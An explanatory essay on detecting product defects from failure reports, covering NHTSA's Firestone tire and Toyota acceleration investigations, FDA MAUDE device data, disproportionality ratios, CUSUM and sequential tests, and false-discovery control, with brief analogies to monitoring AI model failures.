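NHTSA opened its investigation of Firestone's ATX and Wilderness tires in May 2000, when it knew of 90 reports and four deaths. The tread and outer steel belt were peeling away from the rest of the tire, often at high speed, and drivers were losing control. In August Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires, though it thought fewer than half were still in use. The recall covered every ATX tire of one size, but Wilderness AT tires of that size only if they came from Firestone's factory in Decatur, Illinois. NHTSA then had to decide whether the Wilderness AT tires from other factories, made mainly for Ford, had the same defect.

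The agency could have counted failures in several ways. Its own complaint database was large, but many owners had not identified the tire. Firestone's adjustment data, which recorded tires that customers had brought back with problems, probably included many unrelated faults. The agency chose to count claims, which included lawsuits and demands for compensation for injury or for property damage worth more than the tire. Claims usually gave the tire's full identification number, which showed where and when it was made.

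Decatur was much the worst factory by claims, but Claybrook (2001) noted in *Firestone Report Reveals News Data Supporting Recall of Non-Decatur Wilderness AT Tires* that adjustment rates were essentially the same for the different factories. Claybrook, the president of the campaign group Public Citizen, took this as a reason to recall the other factories' tires. The table gives NHTSA's figures for some of the tires made from 1995 to 1997.

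| Tire | Status or vehicle | Tread separation claims | Claims per million tires made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firestone ATX, Decatur | Recalled | 959 | 700.5 |
| Firestone ATX, Joliette | Recalled | 18 | 35.5 |
| Wilderness AT, Wilson, 16-inch | Not recalled | 35 | 63.8 |
| Wilderness AT, Wilson, 15-inch | Not recalled | 71 | 62.1 |
| Wilderness AT, Joliette, 16-inch | Not recalled | 13 | 28.1 |
| Wilderness AT, Joliette, 15-inch | Not recalled | 7 | 10.7 |
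| Goodyear Wrangler RT/S | GM Yukon and Tahoe | 9 | 10.2 |
| Goodyear Wrangler RT/S | Ford Explorer | 4 | 1.2 |

The Goodyear tire in the last row was the most useful comparison. Ford had fitted it to about half the Explorers it built in those years, at the same recommended pressure as the Firestone tires, so the vehicle and the load were the same and the drivers were probably similar. NHTSA found one claim for Goodyear and 486 for Firestone among about 2.4 million original Explorer tires of each make. (The table's four claims seem to come from a larger group that included replacement tires.) Reporting alone could explain that gap only if Goodyear's customers were 486 times less likely to make a claim after a tire came apart.

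The comparison of 486 claims with one is less relevant to the tires still in dispute, because the 486 include tires that Firestone had already recalled. The Wilderness AT tires from Wilson, North Carolina, still had more than 50 times the claim rate of the Goodyear tire on the Explorer. The 15-inch tires from Joliette, Quebec, are harder to judge, because their rate was barely above that of the worst competing tire and each rate was based on fewer than ten claims. When NHTSA calculated hazard rates, which account for tire age and tires no longer in use, the worst competing tire had a much lower rate than any of the four groups of Wilderness tires.

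If anything, differences between the companies' records favoured Firestone, which left out claims without a valid ten-digit tire number. Many of its competitors' claims had incomplete numbers but stayed in the count.

Firestone argued that the claims history of its Wilderness tires was "dramatically better" than that of the recalled ones, but it was comparing tires of different ages. NHTSA compared each group 56 months after the factory made its first tire of that type. At the Wilson factory, the recalled ATX had drawn 3.2 claims per million tires by that point, the 16-inch Wilderness 6.3 and the 15-inch Wilderness 23.3. The 15-inch figure may exaggerate the difference because it includes incidents up to the end of March 2001, when months of news coverage could have encouraged people to claim, while the ATX figure stops in 1995.

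Comparing tires made in the same year avoids this problem. In 1996 the Wilson and Joliette factories were making both types. Claims by March 2001 came to 45.6 per million for the recalled ATX tires, 69.9 for the 15-inch Wilderness and 62.0 for the 16-inch. There were only 13 claims for the ATX and 12 for the 16-inch Wilderness, so chance could explain these differences. But if the Wilderness tires had been dramatically better, their rates should not have been higher.

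### Before and after the design change

In March and April 1998, Firestone thickened the belt wedge, a strip of rubber between the edges of the two steel belts, and changed its material. A thicker wedge should slow the cracks that lead to tread separation. Claims on 15-inch Wilderness tires from Wilson fell 97%, from 54.2 per million for tires made before the change to 1.5 per million for tires made after it.

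The low number of claims on the newer tires could not show whether the new wedge worked. Wilson's tires rarely came apart in their first three years, and Joliette's rarely did in their first four. The newer tires were all under three years old when NHTSA took its figures, so they would have had very few claims even if the wedge had done nothing.

NHTSA also looked for cracks directly, using a laser technique on more than 300 tires. It compared tires with similar tread wear to partly control for differences in age. Tires with the new wedge generally had less severe cracks than those with the old one. They still seemed to crack somewhat earlier than competitors' tires, even though most of the competitors' were older and more of them came from Arizona, where heat ages rubber fastest.

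In October 2001 the agency decided that Wilderness AT tires of the two sizes made before May 1998 were defective when fitted to SUVs. It left out later tires because it would have had to prove a defect to force a recall, but it said it would keep watching them. According to Modern Tire Dealer's *NHTSA says Firestone tire replacement program satisfies its concerns* (2001), Firestone announced the same day that it would replace tires of both sizes, which would end the investigation.

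NHTSA could see that the older Firestone tires were failing in an unusual way without years of claims. Tire makers generally accept that a tire's structure should outlast its tread. Nails, potholes and low pressure can destroy any tire, but the agency argued that these failures would occur randomly in tires of all ages. Firestone's failures became more common as the tires aged, as you would expect if the structure wore out before the tread.

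### Toyota and the effect of publicity

On August 28, 2009, a borrowed Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing four people. Investigators found the accelerator pedal fused to a floor mat meant for another model. In October, Toyota announced a recall of 3.8 million vehicles because a loose floor mat could trap the pedal. In January 2010, it added 1.1 million vehicles to that recall. It also recalled 2.3 million vehicles, many of them already in the first group, because their pedals could stick, and Congress later held hearings.

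NHTSA searched all the complaints it had received between January 2000 and March 5, 2010, and found 3,054 about unintended acceleration in Toyotas of model years 1998 to 2010. About 890 arrived in the nearly ten years before the October recall and about 2,170 (71%) in the five months after it, an increase from fewer than eight a month to more than 430. Complaints about deaths rose even more sharply, from 11 before the recall, covering 15 deaths, to 39 after it, covering 45.

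By the formula above, either the cars had become more than 50 times as dangerous within a few months or people had become much more likely to report incidents. The dates of the incidents suggest that reporting changed. Half of the 39 newly reported fatal incidents were more than two years old, and some dated back to 2001. Over the previous decade, people had filed 64% of all complaints within a month of the incident. In early 2010, they filed 42% of unintended acceleration complaints within a month, and a quarter of all unintended acceleration complaints concerned incidents more than a year old. Complaints about other problems and other manufacturers rose too, and the total the agency received grew from more than 38,000 in 2009 to more than 65,000 in 2010.

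Sorting complaints by incident date removes only part of this effect. A driver whose car lurched forward in January 2010 had probably just seen the news, while someone who had the same experience in 2003 might have sold the car and forgotten about it, so recent months will still look worse than they were. It is safer to use complaints made before the publicity, or records that depend less on the news, such as warranty repairs.

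Complaints can still be useful, and a publicised problem can be real, as the trapped and sticking pedals were. NHTSA had opened an investigation into the floor mats in 2007 based on five complaints. The content of those complaints was more informative than their number, because the drivers described something unusual. They had pressed the accelerator on purpose, and the car had kept going at full power after they took their foot off.

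### The dispute over Toyota's electronics

Many people suspected a different cause, the electronic throttle that the Camry adopted in the 2002 model year. Sensors on the accelerator pedal replaced the cable and sent signals to a computer, which opened the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. NHTSA's detailed review covered 544 complaints about Camrys of model years 2002 to 2006 and 110 about those of 1998 to 2001, which still had the cable. These counts are not adjusted for exposure, and NHTSA's 2004 investigation of the newer Camry had prompted a burst of complaints. NASA instead examined complaints across Toyota's models. If electronic throttles were causing many of the incidents, complaints should have risen as each model adopted them. Complaints rose slightly for some models, fell slightly for others and did not change for the rest.

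NHTSA had asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could open the throttle by themselves. The engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of software and built models of the parts that controlled the throttle. They also took six cars bought from people who had complained and exposed them to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

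They did find a faulty pedal sensor in which a tin whisker, a tiny crystal that can grow on tin plating, had caused a short circuit. The fault could make the throttle jump partly open when the driver pressed the pedal, but releasing the pedal or braking stopped the acceleration. In theory, two such faults together could mimic a pressed accelerator without the computer detecting a fault. Both would need an electrical resistance within a narrow range and would have to occur in the right order. Faults outside that range should be much more common, and the computer would record them. Among 3.4 million Camrys with electronic throttles, NHTSA found 404 warranty claims with fault codes for the pedal signal, too few to suggest that the dangerous combination was occurring.

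This reasoning does not work for a software error that leaves no fault code. NASA looked for such an error in the code and found none, but it warned that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a complex system free of errors, and that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system".

NHTSA separately inspected 58 vehicles after crashes. It excluded 12 that had not accelerated unexpectedly and six that had no usable recorder data. In one of the remaining 40, a floor mat had trapped the pedal. The agency thought the drivers of the other 39 had most likely pressed the wrong pedal. The recorders in 29 of those vehicles showed no braking. This is stronger evidence of a pedal mistake than the accelerator readings, because a fault that imitated the pedal's signal would also have shown up as a pressed pedal. The agency had picked vehicles that were accessible and likely to have data,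 so these results do not reliably show what share of all complaints involved pedal mistakes. It also noted that the 2002 Camry's accelerator was closer to the brake than before and felt more like the brake, but it had no evidence that this led to more mistakes.

The government's announcement was firmer than NASA's report. Work Truck's *DOT Finds No Electronic Flaws in Toyotas Cause Unintended Acceleration* (2011) quotes the government as declaring that "the verdict is in". Not everyone accepted this. By July 2011, Quality Control Systems Corp. was trying to reproduce the agency's complaint and warranty statistics in *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA's Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011). A jury considered the software in October 2013, in a case where the software specialist Michael Barr testified against Toyota. The jury found that deficiencies in the electronic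 throttle system could have caused unintended acceleration, according to doc.surf's *2009 2011 toyota vehicle recalls*.

The jury and the agencies could both be right, because the jury was deciding one case while the agencies were trying to explain thousands of complaints. If a software fault had caused one in every 200 of the Toyota complaints, it would have accounted for about 15 of the 3,054, far too few for any comparison of complaint rates to detect.

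## Finding unusual patterns when exposure is unknown

NHTSA could compare Firestone's tires with Goodyear's because it knew how many of each Ford had fitted to its Explorers. The FDA often has no such figure for a medical device, because failure reports don't include how often people used it. Outsiders who study an AI model's failures have the same difficulty if the developer doesn't publish how many conversations the model handles. Without that number, they can still check whether one problem makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports.

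### Medical device reports and MAUDE

Companies and hospitals in the United States have different duties to report certain events. The table combines the rules in FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* with the definition of a reportable event in *Study of Adverse Events Associated With the Use of Medical Devices*.

| Who | Must report to the FDA | Must report to the manufacturer |
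|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, malfunctions | Not applicable |
| Importers | Deaths, serious injuries | Deaths, serious injuries, malfunctions |
| Hospitals and other facilities that use devices | Deaths | Deaths, serious injuries |
| Doctors and patients | Nothing, but they may report voluntarily | Nothing |

Device manufacturers must report a malfunction that could contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was harmed. They have 30 days, or five working days in urgent cases. A serious injury in a hospital usually reaches the FDA through the company whose product is under suspicion. Manufacturers file more than 95% of all reports (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

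The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE database, which covers the last ten years and grows every month. An entry can include the brand and model, the date of the event, codes for what happened to the device and the patient, a written account and the manufacturer's own findings. One entry may summarise many events. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* describes a study of more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, of which about 2.87 million concerned malfunctions, 1.55 million injuries and 13,587 deaths. Manufacturers filed 13.6% of the reports late, and more than two-thirds of the late ones came over six months after the company learned of the event. Anyone looking for a recent rise should therefore sort by the date of the event and treat the latest months as incomplete.

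The FDA warns against using these reports to work out how often a device fails, or whether it fails more often than it used to or than a rival does. Many events go unreported, often nobody has checked that the device was at fault, and the agency doesn't know how often people use each device.

*When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* discusses researchers who estimated a rate by dividing reports of unnecessary shocks from implanted defibrillators by the number of devices distributed. They got 3.5% for models whose wire lies under the skin and 0.2% for models whose wires run through a vein into the heart. But a clinical trial and large patient registries had found similar rates for the two types. If the trial and registries are right, most of the gap comes from differences in how often shocks were reported. Doctors may have reported more of the shocks from under-the-skin models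 because they were less sure how to deal with them.

Such calculations are about to become easier. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for reports on the products it regulates, and planned to replace MAUDE with it by the end of May. *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE in August. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), which the law firm Morgan Lewis wrote for its corporate clients, explains that companies' reporting duties stay the same. But the public will probably be able to chart device reports and compare products with much less effort, and the firm expects more misreadings of the data.

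### Comparing shares of reports

Disproportionality means that a problem makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. Suppose 20 of a device's 400 reports (5%) mention an unexpected shutdown, compared with 300 of the 30,000 reports (1%) for other devices.

| | Mention a shutdown | Don't mention one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This device | $a$ = 20 | $b$ = 380 | 400 |
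| Other devices | $c$ = 300 | $d$ = 29,700 | 30,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{20/400}{300/30{,}000} = \frac{5\%}{1\%} = 5.$$

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares shutdown reports with the remaining reports, instead of with the total:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{20 \times 29{,}700}{380 \times 300} \approx 5.2.$$

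The two are close whenever the problem makes up a small share of reports. The odds ratio makes it easier to see why the method can work without an exposure figure. Let $f_1$ be this device's shutdown rate and $g_1$ its rate of all other problems, with $f_0$ and $g_0$ for the other devices. If people report shutdowns as readily as they report a device's other problems, the exposure and reporting rate from the previous section's formula appear in both $a$ and $b$ and cancel out. The same happens with $c$ and $d$, which leaves

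$$\text{ROR} = \frac{f_1/f_0}{g_1/g_0}.$$

If other problems are equally common on all the devices, the denominator is 1, and the ratio shows how many times more often this device shuts down than the others. The ratio stays the same even if this device's owners complain twice as much as other owners, provided they complain twice as much about everything.

### Two reports in 40

Suppose a newer device has only 40 reports, and two mention a shutdown. Its PRR is also 5, but one fewer shutdown report would halve it. If the true share of shutdown reports were 1%, the chance of at least two in 40 would be about 6%. For the older device, the chance of at least 20 in 400 would be about one in 100 million. A regulator screening 10,000 combinations of device and problem, each with 40 reports and a true share of 1%, would find a PRR of at least 5 in about 600 of them.

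A confidence interval shows part of the difference. *Baricitinib in chronic kidney disease*, a drug study, uses the standard formula, in which the 95% limits are

$$\exp\left(\ln \text{PRR} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{a+b}+\frac{1}{c}-\frac{1}{c+d}}\right).$$

The interval runs from 3.2 to 7.8 for 20 in 400, and from 1.3 to 19.4 for 2 in 40. Even the interval for the weak result stays above 1, partly because the formula is unreliable for such small counts. The baricitinib study therefore also requires at least three reports before it counts a result as a signal.

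A cut-off at three treats two reports as worthless and three as possibly sufficient. Bayesian shrinkage discounts small counts gradually. It starts from the assumption that the true ratio is probably near 1, and moves away from 1 only as far as the number of reports justifies. One such measure is the information component,

$$\text{IC} = \log_2\frac{\text{observed}+0.5}{\text{expected}+0.5}.$$

The observed number is $a$. The expected number is the device's total reports multiplied by the problem's share of all reports, including those about the device itself. That gives 400 × 320/30,400 = 4.21 for the older device and 40 × 302/30,040 = 0.40 for the newer one. An information component of 0 means the observed and expected numbers match, and each extra point means a doubling.

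| | 20 in 400 | 2 in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 5 | 5 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| The same after adding 0.5 to each | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Information component | 2.12 | 1.47 |
| Lower 95% limit | 1.42 | −1.12 |

Adding half a report hardly changes an expected count of 4.21, but it more than doubles one of 0.40. The effect is larger still for very rare combinations. One report against an expected 0.001 gives a raw ratio of 1,000, which shrinks to 3, while twenty reports against an expected two give a ratio of 10, which shrinks only to 8.2.

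The lower limits in the table come from treating the added half as prior evidence for a ratio of 1. According to *PDL1 inhibitors may be associated with a lower risk of allograft rejection*, investigators commonly count a result as a signal when the lower limit is above zero. The older device easily meets this threshold, since its lower limit corresponds to 2.7 times the expected number of reports. The newer device does not meet it, because its reports are compatible with a true ratio below one-half.

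Lagakos and DuMouchel applied a related method to MAUDE reports about shunts, tubes that drain fluid from around the brain. The highest of their 108 ratios of observed to expected reports, 7.26, came from a single report of bleeding with one manufacturer's shunt. Another manufacturer had 91 reports of shunts disconnecting or fracturing, against an expected 47, a ratio of only 1.93. The model used the shunt data to estimate how much to shrink each ratio. It reduced 7.26 to 1.04 but 1.93 only to 1.85, which put the disconnections and fractures at the top of the list. Other publications had also described excess disconnections in that manufacturer's shunts.

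Adding half a report would not have been enough to rank these events correctly. The single report of bleeding still has an information component of 1.23, above the 0.94 for the 91 disconnections. Ranking by the lower limit puts them in the right order, because the limit is about −2.6 for the bleeding and 0.6 for the disconnections.

In *Sources of Safety Data and Statistical Strategies for Design and Analysis*, Izem, Sanchez-Kam and colleagues (2018) report that the World Health Organization's drug monitoring centre in Uppsala uses the information component and that the FDA uses DuMouchel's method for drugs.

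### How the ratios can mislead

A PRR of 5 doesn't mean a device is five times as likely to shut down. If the maker of the older device halved every other problem, shutdowns would go from 20 of 400 reports to 20 of 210. The ratio would rise from 5 to 9.5 even though the device had only improved. Conversely, a device that failed ten times as often as its rivals in every way would have a ratio of 1 for every problem.

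*Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* found that strokes and mini-strokes made up a raised share of the reports on Varipulse, one of several catheters that treat irregular heartbeats, but it had only 403 reports on that catheter. According to the study, such shares don't measure the risk per procedure and can't show which catheter is safer. However, Varipulse's manufacturer had also issued a safety communication in 2025.

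A heavily reported problem can also hide another one, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose a recall for overheating brings in 3,600 more reports about the older device. Its 20 shutdowns are now 0.5% of 4,000 reports, and the PRR falls from 5 to 0.5. Masking can also come from the comparison group. If a well-known shutdown fault in one rival device added 1,500 reports, the comparison share would rise from 1% to 5.7%, and the PRR would fall from 5 to about 0.9. In either case, an investigator who notices the dominant problem or product can remove its reports and recalculate.

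Comparison devices may also share the fault. If every manufacturer buys the same bad battery, shutdowns may make up 5% of reports on every device, and the ratio will be 1 for all of them. Comparing with devices that use another battery would reveal the problem. But a very broad comparison group can also mislead. A defibrillator would have a very high ratio for electric shocks when compared with all other devices, because most of them can't deliver one.

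Differences between users can produce a high ratio even when the product has no effect. Lagakos and DuMouchel mention an association between many vaccines and cot death. Cot death by definition occurs only in infants, who also receive a large share of vaccines. The association disappears when the comparison is limited to reports about infants. The usual remedy is to group the reports by age, sex and year, calculate the expected number in each group, and add these numbers together. Grouping by year matters because a new product would otherwise seem to have unusually many reports of any problem whose code is also new.

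All these ratios also depend on how someone sorted the reports. The shunt analysis searched the written accounts for key terms and found a match in only 784 of 2,472 reports. One of the terms for air inside the skull was "air", which a search for parts of words would also find in "repair". The catheter study's program could not recognise denials, so it might have counted a report that the patient had no stroke as a stroke.

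### Experience with real devices

Device reports are harder to analyse in this way than drug reports. There are more devices than drugs, and manufacturers change them more often, so each version has fewer users and reports. AI models have the same problem when developers replace or modify them every few months. But it is often easier to see how a device fails. If a faulty device gives a patient an electric shock, an engineer who inspects it may find the cause without statistics.

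Few researchers have tested disproportionality on devices. *Challenges Associated with the Safety Signal Detection Process for Medical Devices* (Pane, Verhamme and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the literature up to January 2017 and found 24 relevant articles among more than 20,000. Ten discussed methods for detecting signals, and only two of those applied disproportionality to a database of reports, one for cochlear implants and one for implanted defibrillators. The review found no agreement on which method to use and large differences in how databases code the same problem. It also describes later comparisons of methods, where a likelihood ratio test designed to limit the chance of false alarms across many combinations flagged fewer signals than the others. It is hard to say whether flagging fewer signals is an advantage without knowing which ones were real.

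*Medical device active surveillance of spontaneous reports* (2020) covered 105 articles. Of these, 84% used registries, and only 14% looked for problems with devices rather than studying the results of surgery. The paper recommends several approaches, including disproportionality and sequential tests, which check data repeatedly as they arrive. This is a reasonable suggestion about what to try given how few examples exist, but there is little evidence on how many device defects disproportionality ratios find or miss.

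Device reports have been useful. *Study calls for proactive surveillance of device AEs* (Schneider, 2020) describes an analysis of the 93 new safety communications about devices that the FDA issued from 2011 to 2019. Direct reports from patients, health workers or manufacturers triggered 44 of them (47%), more than any other source. The FDA's own assessments, such as inspections and required studies, triggered another 32. According to MedTech Dive, a third of the communications that began with direct reports concerned a risk of death, compared with 8% of the others.

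These figures start from problems that the FDA eventually announced, so they can't show how many it missed. They also don't show that calculating ratios helped, since a few detailed accounts of the same fault may have been enough. The median communication came ten years after the device's approval or clearance. More recent figures are less informative. FDA's *Postmarket Device Safety-Related Communications* counts 51 communications in 2023 and 2024 and lists device reports as one of 11 kinds of supporting information, but gives no breakdown.

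### TruDi before and after AI

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning. By then the system had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, found at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since the change. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of the cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

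Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and the alleged injuries. The company is right that a report does not establish a cause. But many of these reports also allege a specific fault in the device, and the reply does not explain why the number of reports rose.

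The number of reports rose, and chance is a very poor explanation. There were eight reports in about three years, then 100 in about four. At the old rate, the later period would have produced about 11. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, but even if every later incident had produced two, there would still have been about 50 incidents.

Growth in use could explain the rise if surgeons performed about nine times as many TruDi operations a year in the later period. Such growth is possible, because the earlier period includes the launch, when few hospitals would have had the system, and the first year of the pandemic, when many postponed routine surgery. Reporting may also have changed after the lawsuits and the change of owner. We can't separate these explanations using the counts alone, and the FDA warns against using them to compare event rates over time.

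Disproportionality analysis could work without knowing the number of operations, but eight earlier reports are too few for a useful comparison. If four of those eight had concerned wrong instrument positions, against 80 of the 100 later ones, the PRR would be 1.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 3.2. A comparison with other sinus navigation systems over the same years would provide more data, especially if some had no AI.

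Even a real increase in failures after 2021 would not show that AI caused it. The machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chose. The alleged errors mostly concern the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. The new software could still have disturbed the tracking, but so could a change in hardware or in how hospitals set up the system.

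Two patients who had strokes after operations in 2022 and 2023 have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. One suit claims that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. According to the suits, the same surgeon performed both operations, so the device is not the only factor the cases share.

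Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That is about 8%, which is hard to interpret without the share for similar devices that don't use AI. The standard codes don't help much because one top-level category covers both ordinary programs and AI systems, as *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* explains. Individual reports may also be wrong. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, but the company reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one.

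For TruDi, the most useful missing data are the number of operations each year and the software version used in each operation. Companies sometimes share such data. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel used in prostate cancer treatment, used yearly US sales figures from the manufacturer alongside the MAUDE reports.

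## Watching a failure rate over time without false alarms

The TruDi reports allowed one comparison, between the years before and after the software change. Most monitoring involves repeated comparisons, because reports keep arriving and someone checks every week or month whether the product has got worse. Each check adds another chance of mistaking random variation for a defect.

When nothing is wrong, a single significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. Testing each week's new reports means running 52 tests a year, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm to $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93%.

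Testing the running total each week is somewhat better, because successive totals share most of their data, but the risk of a false alarm still grows with each check. For evenly spaced checks on data that roughly follow a bell curve, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five checks, 25% after 20 and 32% after 50. It approaches 100% if the checks never stop, because random variation eventually pushes the total past the 5% limit. The result on that day looks the same as one from a single planned test, so you can't detect the problem from the result alone.

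### Two ways to keep a running score

Take the product from the first section, which normally has two failures a month and would have four if it developed a defect. A single month's count usually misses such a change. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries small excesses forward from one month to the next. Each month the investigator adds the new failures to a score, subtracts a fixed allowance and resets the score to zero if it has gone negative:

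$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k).$$

Here $x_t$ is the month's count and $k$ is the allowance, which lies between the normal rate and the rate worth detecting. For Poisson counts, the best value of $k$ is the difference between the two rates divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. That gives $2/\ln 2 = 2.885$, which I round to 3 below. Without the reset, a product with years of good service would have a very negative score, and a new fault would take a long time to show.

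A sequential probability ratio test compares two explanations directly. The investigator works out how many times likelier the counts so far would be at four failures a month than at two. For a month with $x$ failures, that ratio is

$$\frac{P(x \mid 4)}{P(x \mid 2)} = 2^x e^{-2}.$$

So each failure doubles the ratio, and each month that passes multiplies it by 0.135. The investigator starts at 1, multiplies in each new month and stops at either of two limits. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and $\beta$ the acceptable chance of missing a real doubling, the limits are approximately

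$$\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 20%, the thresholds for the likelihood ratio are 16 and 0.21. If the ratio is 16 or above, the investigator concludes that the failure rate has doubled. If it is 0.21 or below, the investigator clears the product. If it is between the two, the investigator waits another month.

The table applies both methods to eight invented months, with a CUSUM alarm at 5.

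| Month | Failures | CUSUM score | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 (cleared, restart at 1) |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 10.2 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 22.0 (alarm) |
| 8 | 5 | 6 (alarm) | |

No month had more than five failures, and a healthy product reaches five in about one month out of 19. The evidence came from five consecutive months with at least three failures each.

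The probability ratio test cleared the product in month 3, which was reasonable because six failures in three months is exactly the normal rate. But once the test had stopped, it couldn't detect a rise that began the next month, so the investigator had to restart it. The test is best suited to a one-time question, such as whether a particular update doubled the failure rate, while a CUSUM is suited to monitoring a product for years. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the probability ratio test also adds each month's count and subtracts 2.885, so a CUSUM is roughly the same test with an automatic restart.

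The review *Medical device active surveillance of spontaneous reports* found that the probability ratio test belonged to the most commonly cited family of methods, at 70%. It also found a median gap of eight years between collecting the data and publishing, so most of this work was too late to warn anyone.

### What the threshold costs

Both methods need a normal rate and a rate worth detecting, and these rates must rise and fall with exposure. The probability ratio test also needs the two error rates, and the CUSUM needs an alarm threshold. For this product, assuming Poisson counts and a score that starts at zero, the average times to an alarm are as follows.

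| CUSUM alarm at | Average time to a false alarm (rate still 2) | Average time to catch a doubling (rate now 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85 months | 4.2 months |
| 5 | 188 months | 5.2 months |
| 6 | 412 months | 6.2 months |

Raising the threshold by one point delays detection by a month and more than doubles the time between false alarms. That is a good trade for a minor fault but perhaps a bad one for a fatal fault. Setting the alarm to go off at seven or more failures in any single month would give a false alarm about every 221 months, but it would take nine months on average to detect the doubling in the failure rate. The CUSUM with a threshold of 5 detects it in a little over half that time, and its false alarms are almost as rare.

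Lowering the false-alarm rate also delays detection in the probability ratio test. Cutting the rate from 5% to 1% raises the upper limit from 16 to 80. In the example, the ratio would pass 80 in month 8, one month after passing 16.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed normal rate, and a modest error in that rate does more damage than a poor choice of threshold. If the product has 2.5 failures a month when healthy but the investigator has assumed two, the CUSUM with a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every 40 months instead of every 188.

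In a busy online service, such as a general-purpose AI model, failures accumulate faster, so both detections and false alarms come sooner. If the service normally has two failures of some kind an hour, the chart would catch a doubling in about five hours but give a false alarm roughly every eight days. Raising the threshold to 14 would increase the time between false alarms to about 20 years, and detection would still take only about 14 hours. Such a service is more likely to have difficulty with the number of charts.

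### Two thousand comparisons

A regulator that tests each of 2,000 product-component pairs at the 1% level should expect about 20 false signals per round, even if all the products are sound. Monthly rounds would produce about 240 a year. A developer that tracks 50 kinds of failure across 40 products built on its model also has 2,000 pairs to test.

One remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false signal in a round at 1% would mean testing each pair at the 0.0005% level. A component that normally has two failures a month would then need 12 in one month to trigger a signal. This makes sense if a single false signal has serious consequences, but it would miss most real defects.

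Investigators can usually tolerate some false signals if most of the signals on their list are real, and false discovery rate control aims for such a list. It uses each pair's p-value, the chance of a count at least that high if nothing is wrong. The investigator ranks the pairs from the smallest p-value to the largest. The limit for each rank is the rank times the tolerated share of false signals, divided by the number of tests. With a tolerated share of 10% and 2,000 tests, the limit is 0.00005 times the rank.

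| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.00010 |
| 3 | 0.00017 | 0.00015 |
| 4 | 0.00019 | 0.00020 |
| 5 | 0.00031 | 0.00025 |
| 6 | 0.00060 | 0.00030 |

If the fourth pair is the last one within its limit, the investigator flags it and every pair ranked above it, including the third, which exceeded its own limit. If the tests are independent, at most 10% of the flagged pairs will be false alarms, on average over many rounds.

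The correction can't fix p-values that were wrong to begin with. If a news story doubles complaints about a whole brand, dozens of components with no defect will have tiny p-values.

### Choosing the boundary after seeing the cases

Some comparisons are harder to count because nobody wrote them down. Suppose an investigator notices six failures between March 9 and April 7 in a product that averages two a month. The chance of at least six failures is 1.7% for a month chosen in advance, 18% for at least one of the 12 calendar months in a year, and more than 40% for at least one month-long period starting on any day of the year. The third figure is the relevant one because the investigator chose the dates after seeing the failures.

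The same thing happens when someone picks the software version, region or group of users after seeing where the failures fell. It is safer to base boundaries on something other than the failures, such as the date of an update or the start of a production batch. Methods called scan statistics calculate the chance of a cluster anywhere in the searched range.

A simpler check is to find suspicious patterns in one set of reports and test them on holdout data, a separate set that played no part in the search. If 20 false signals survive the first round of 2,000 tests, retesting only those pairs at 1% on fresh data should leave about one false signal every five rounds. Splitting old reports at random gives weaker protection than waiting for new ones, because a burst of publicity would inflate the counts in both halves. But if the failures are hurting people, more may be hurt during the wait.

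### The five tests NHTSA used in 2015

NHTSA ran statistical tests on manufacturers' quarterly data for years before anyone established what a normal score was. The 2015 audit by DOT OIG lists five of these tests.

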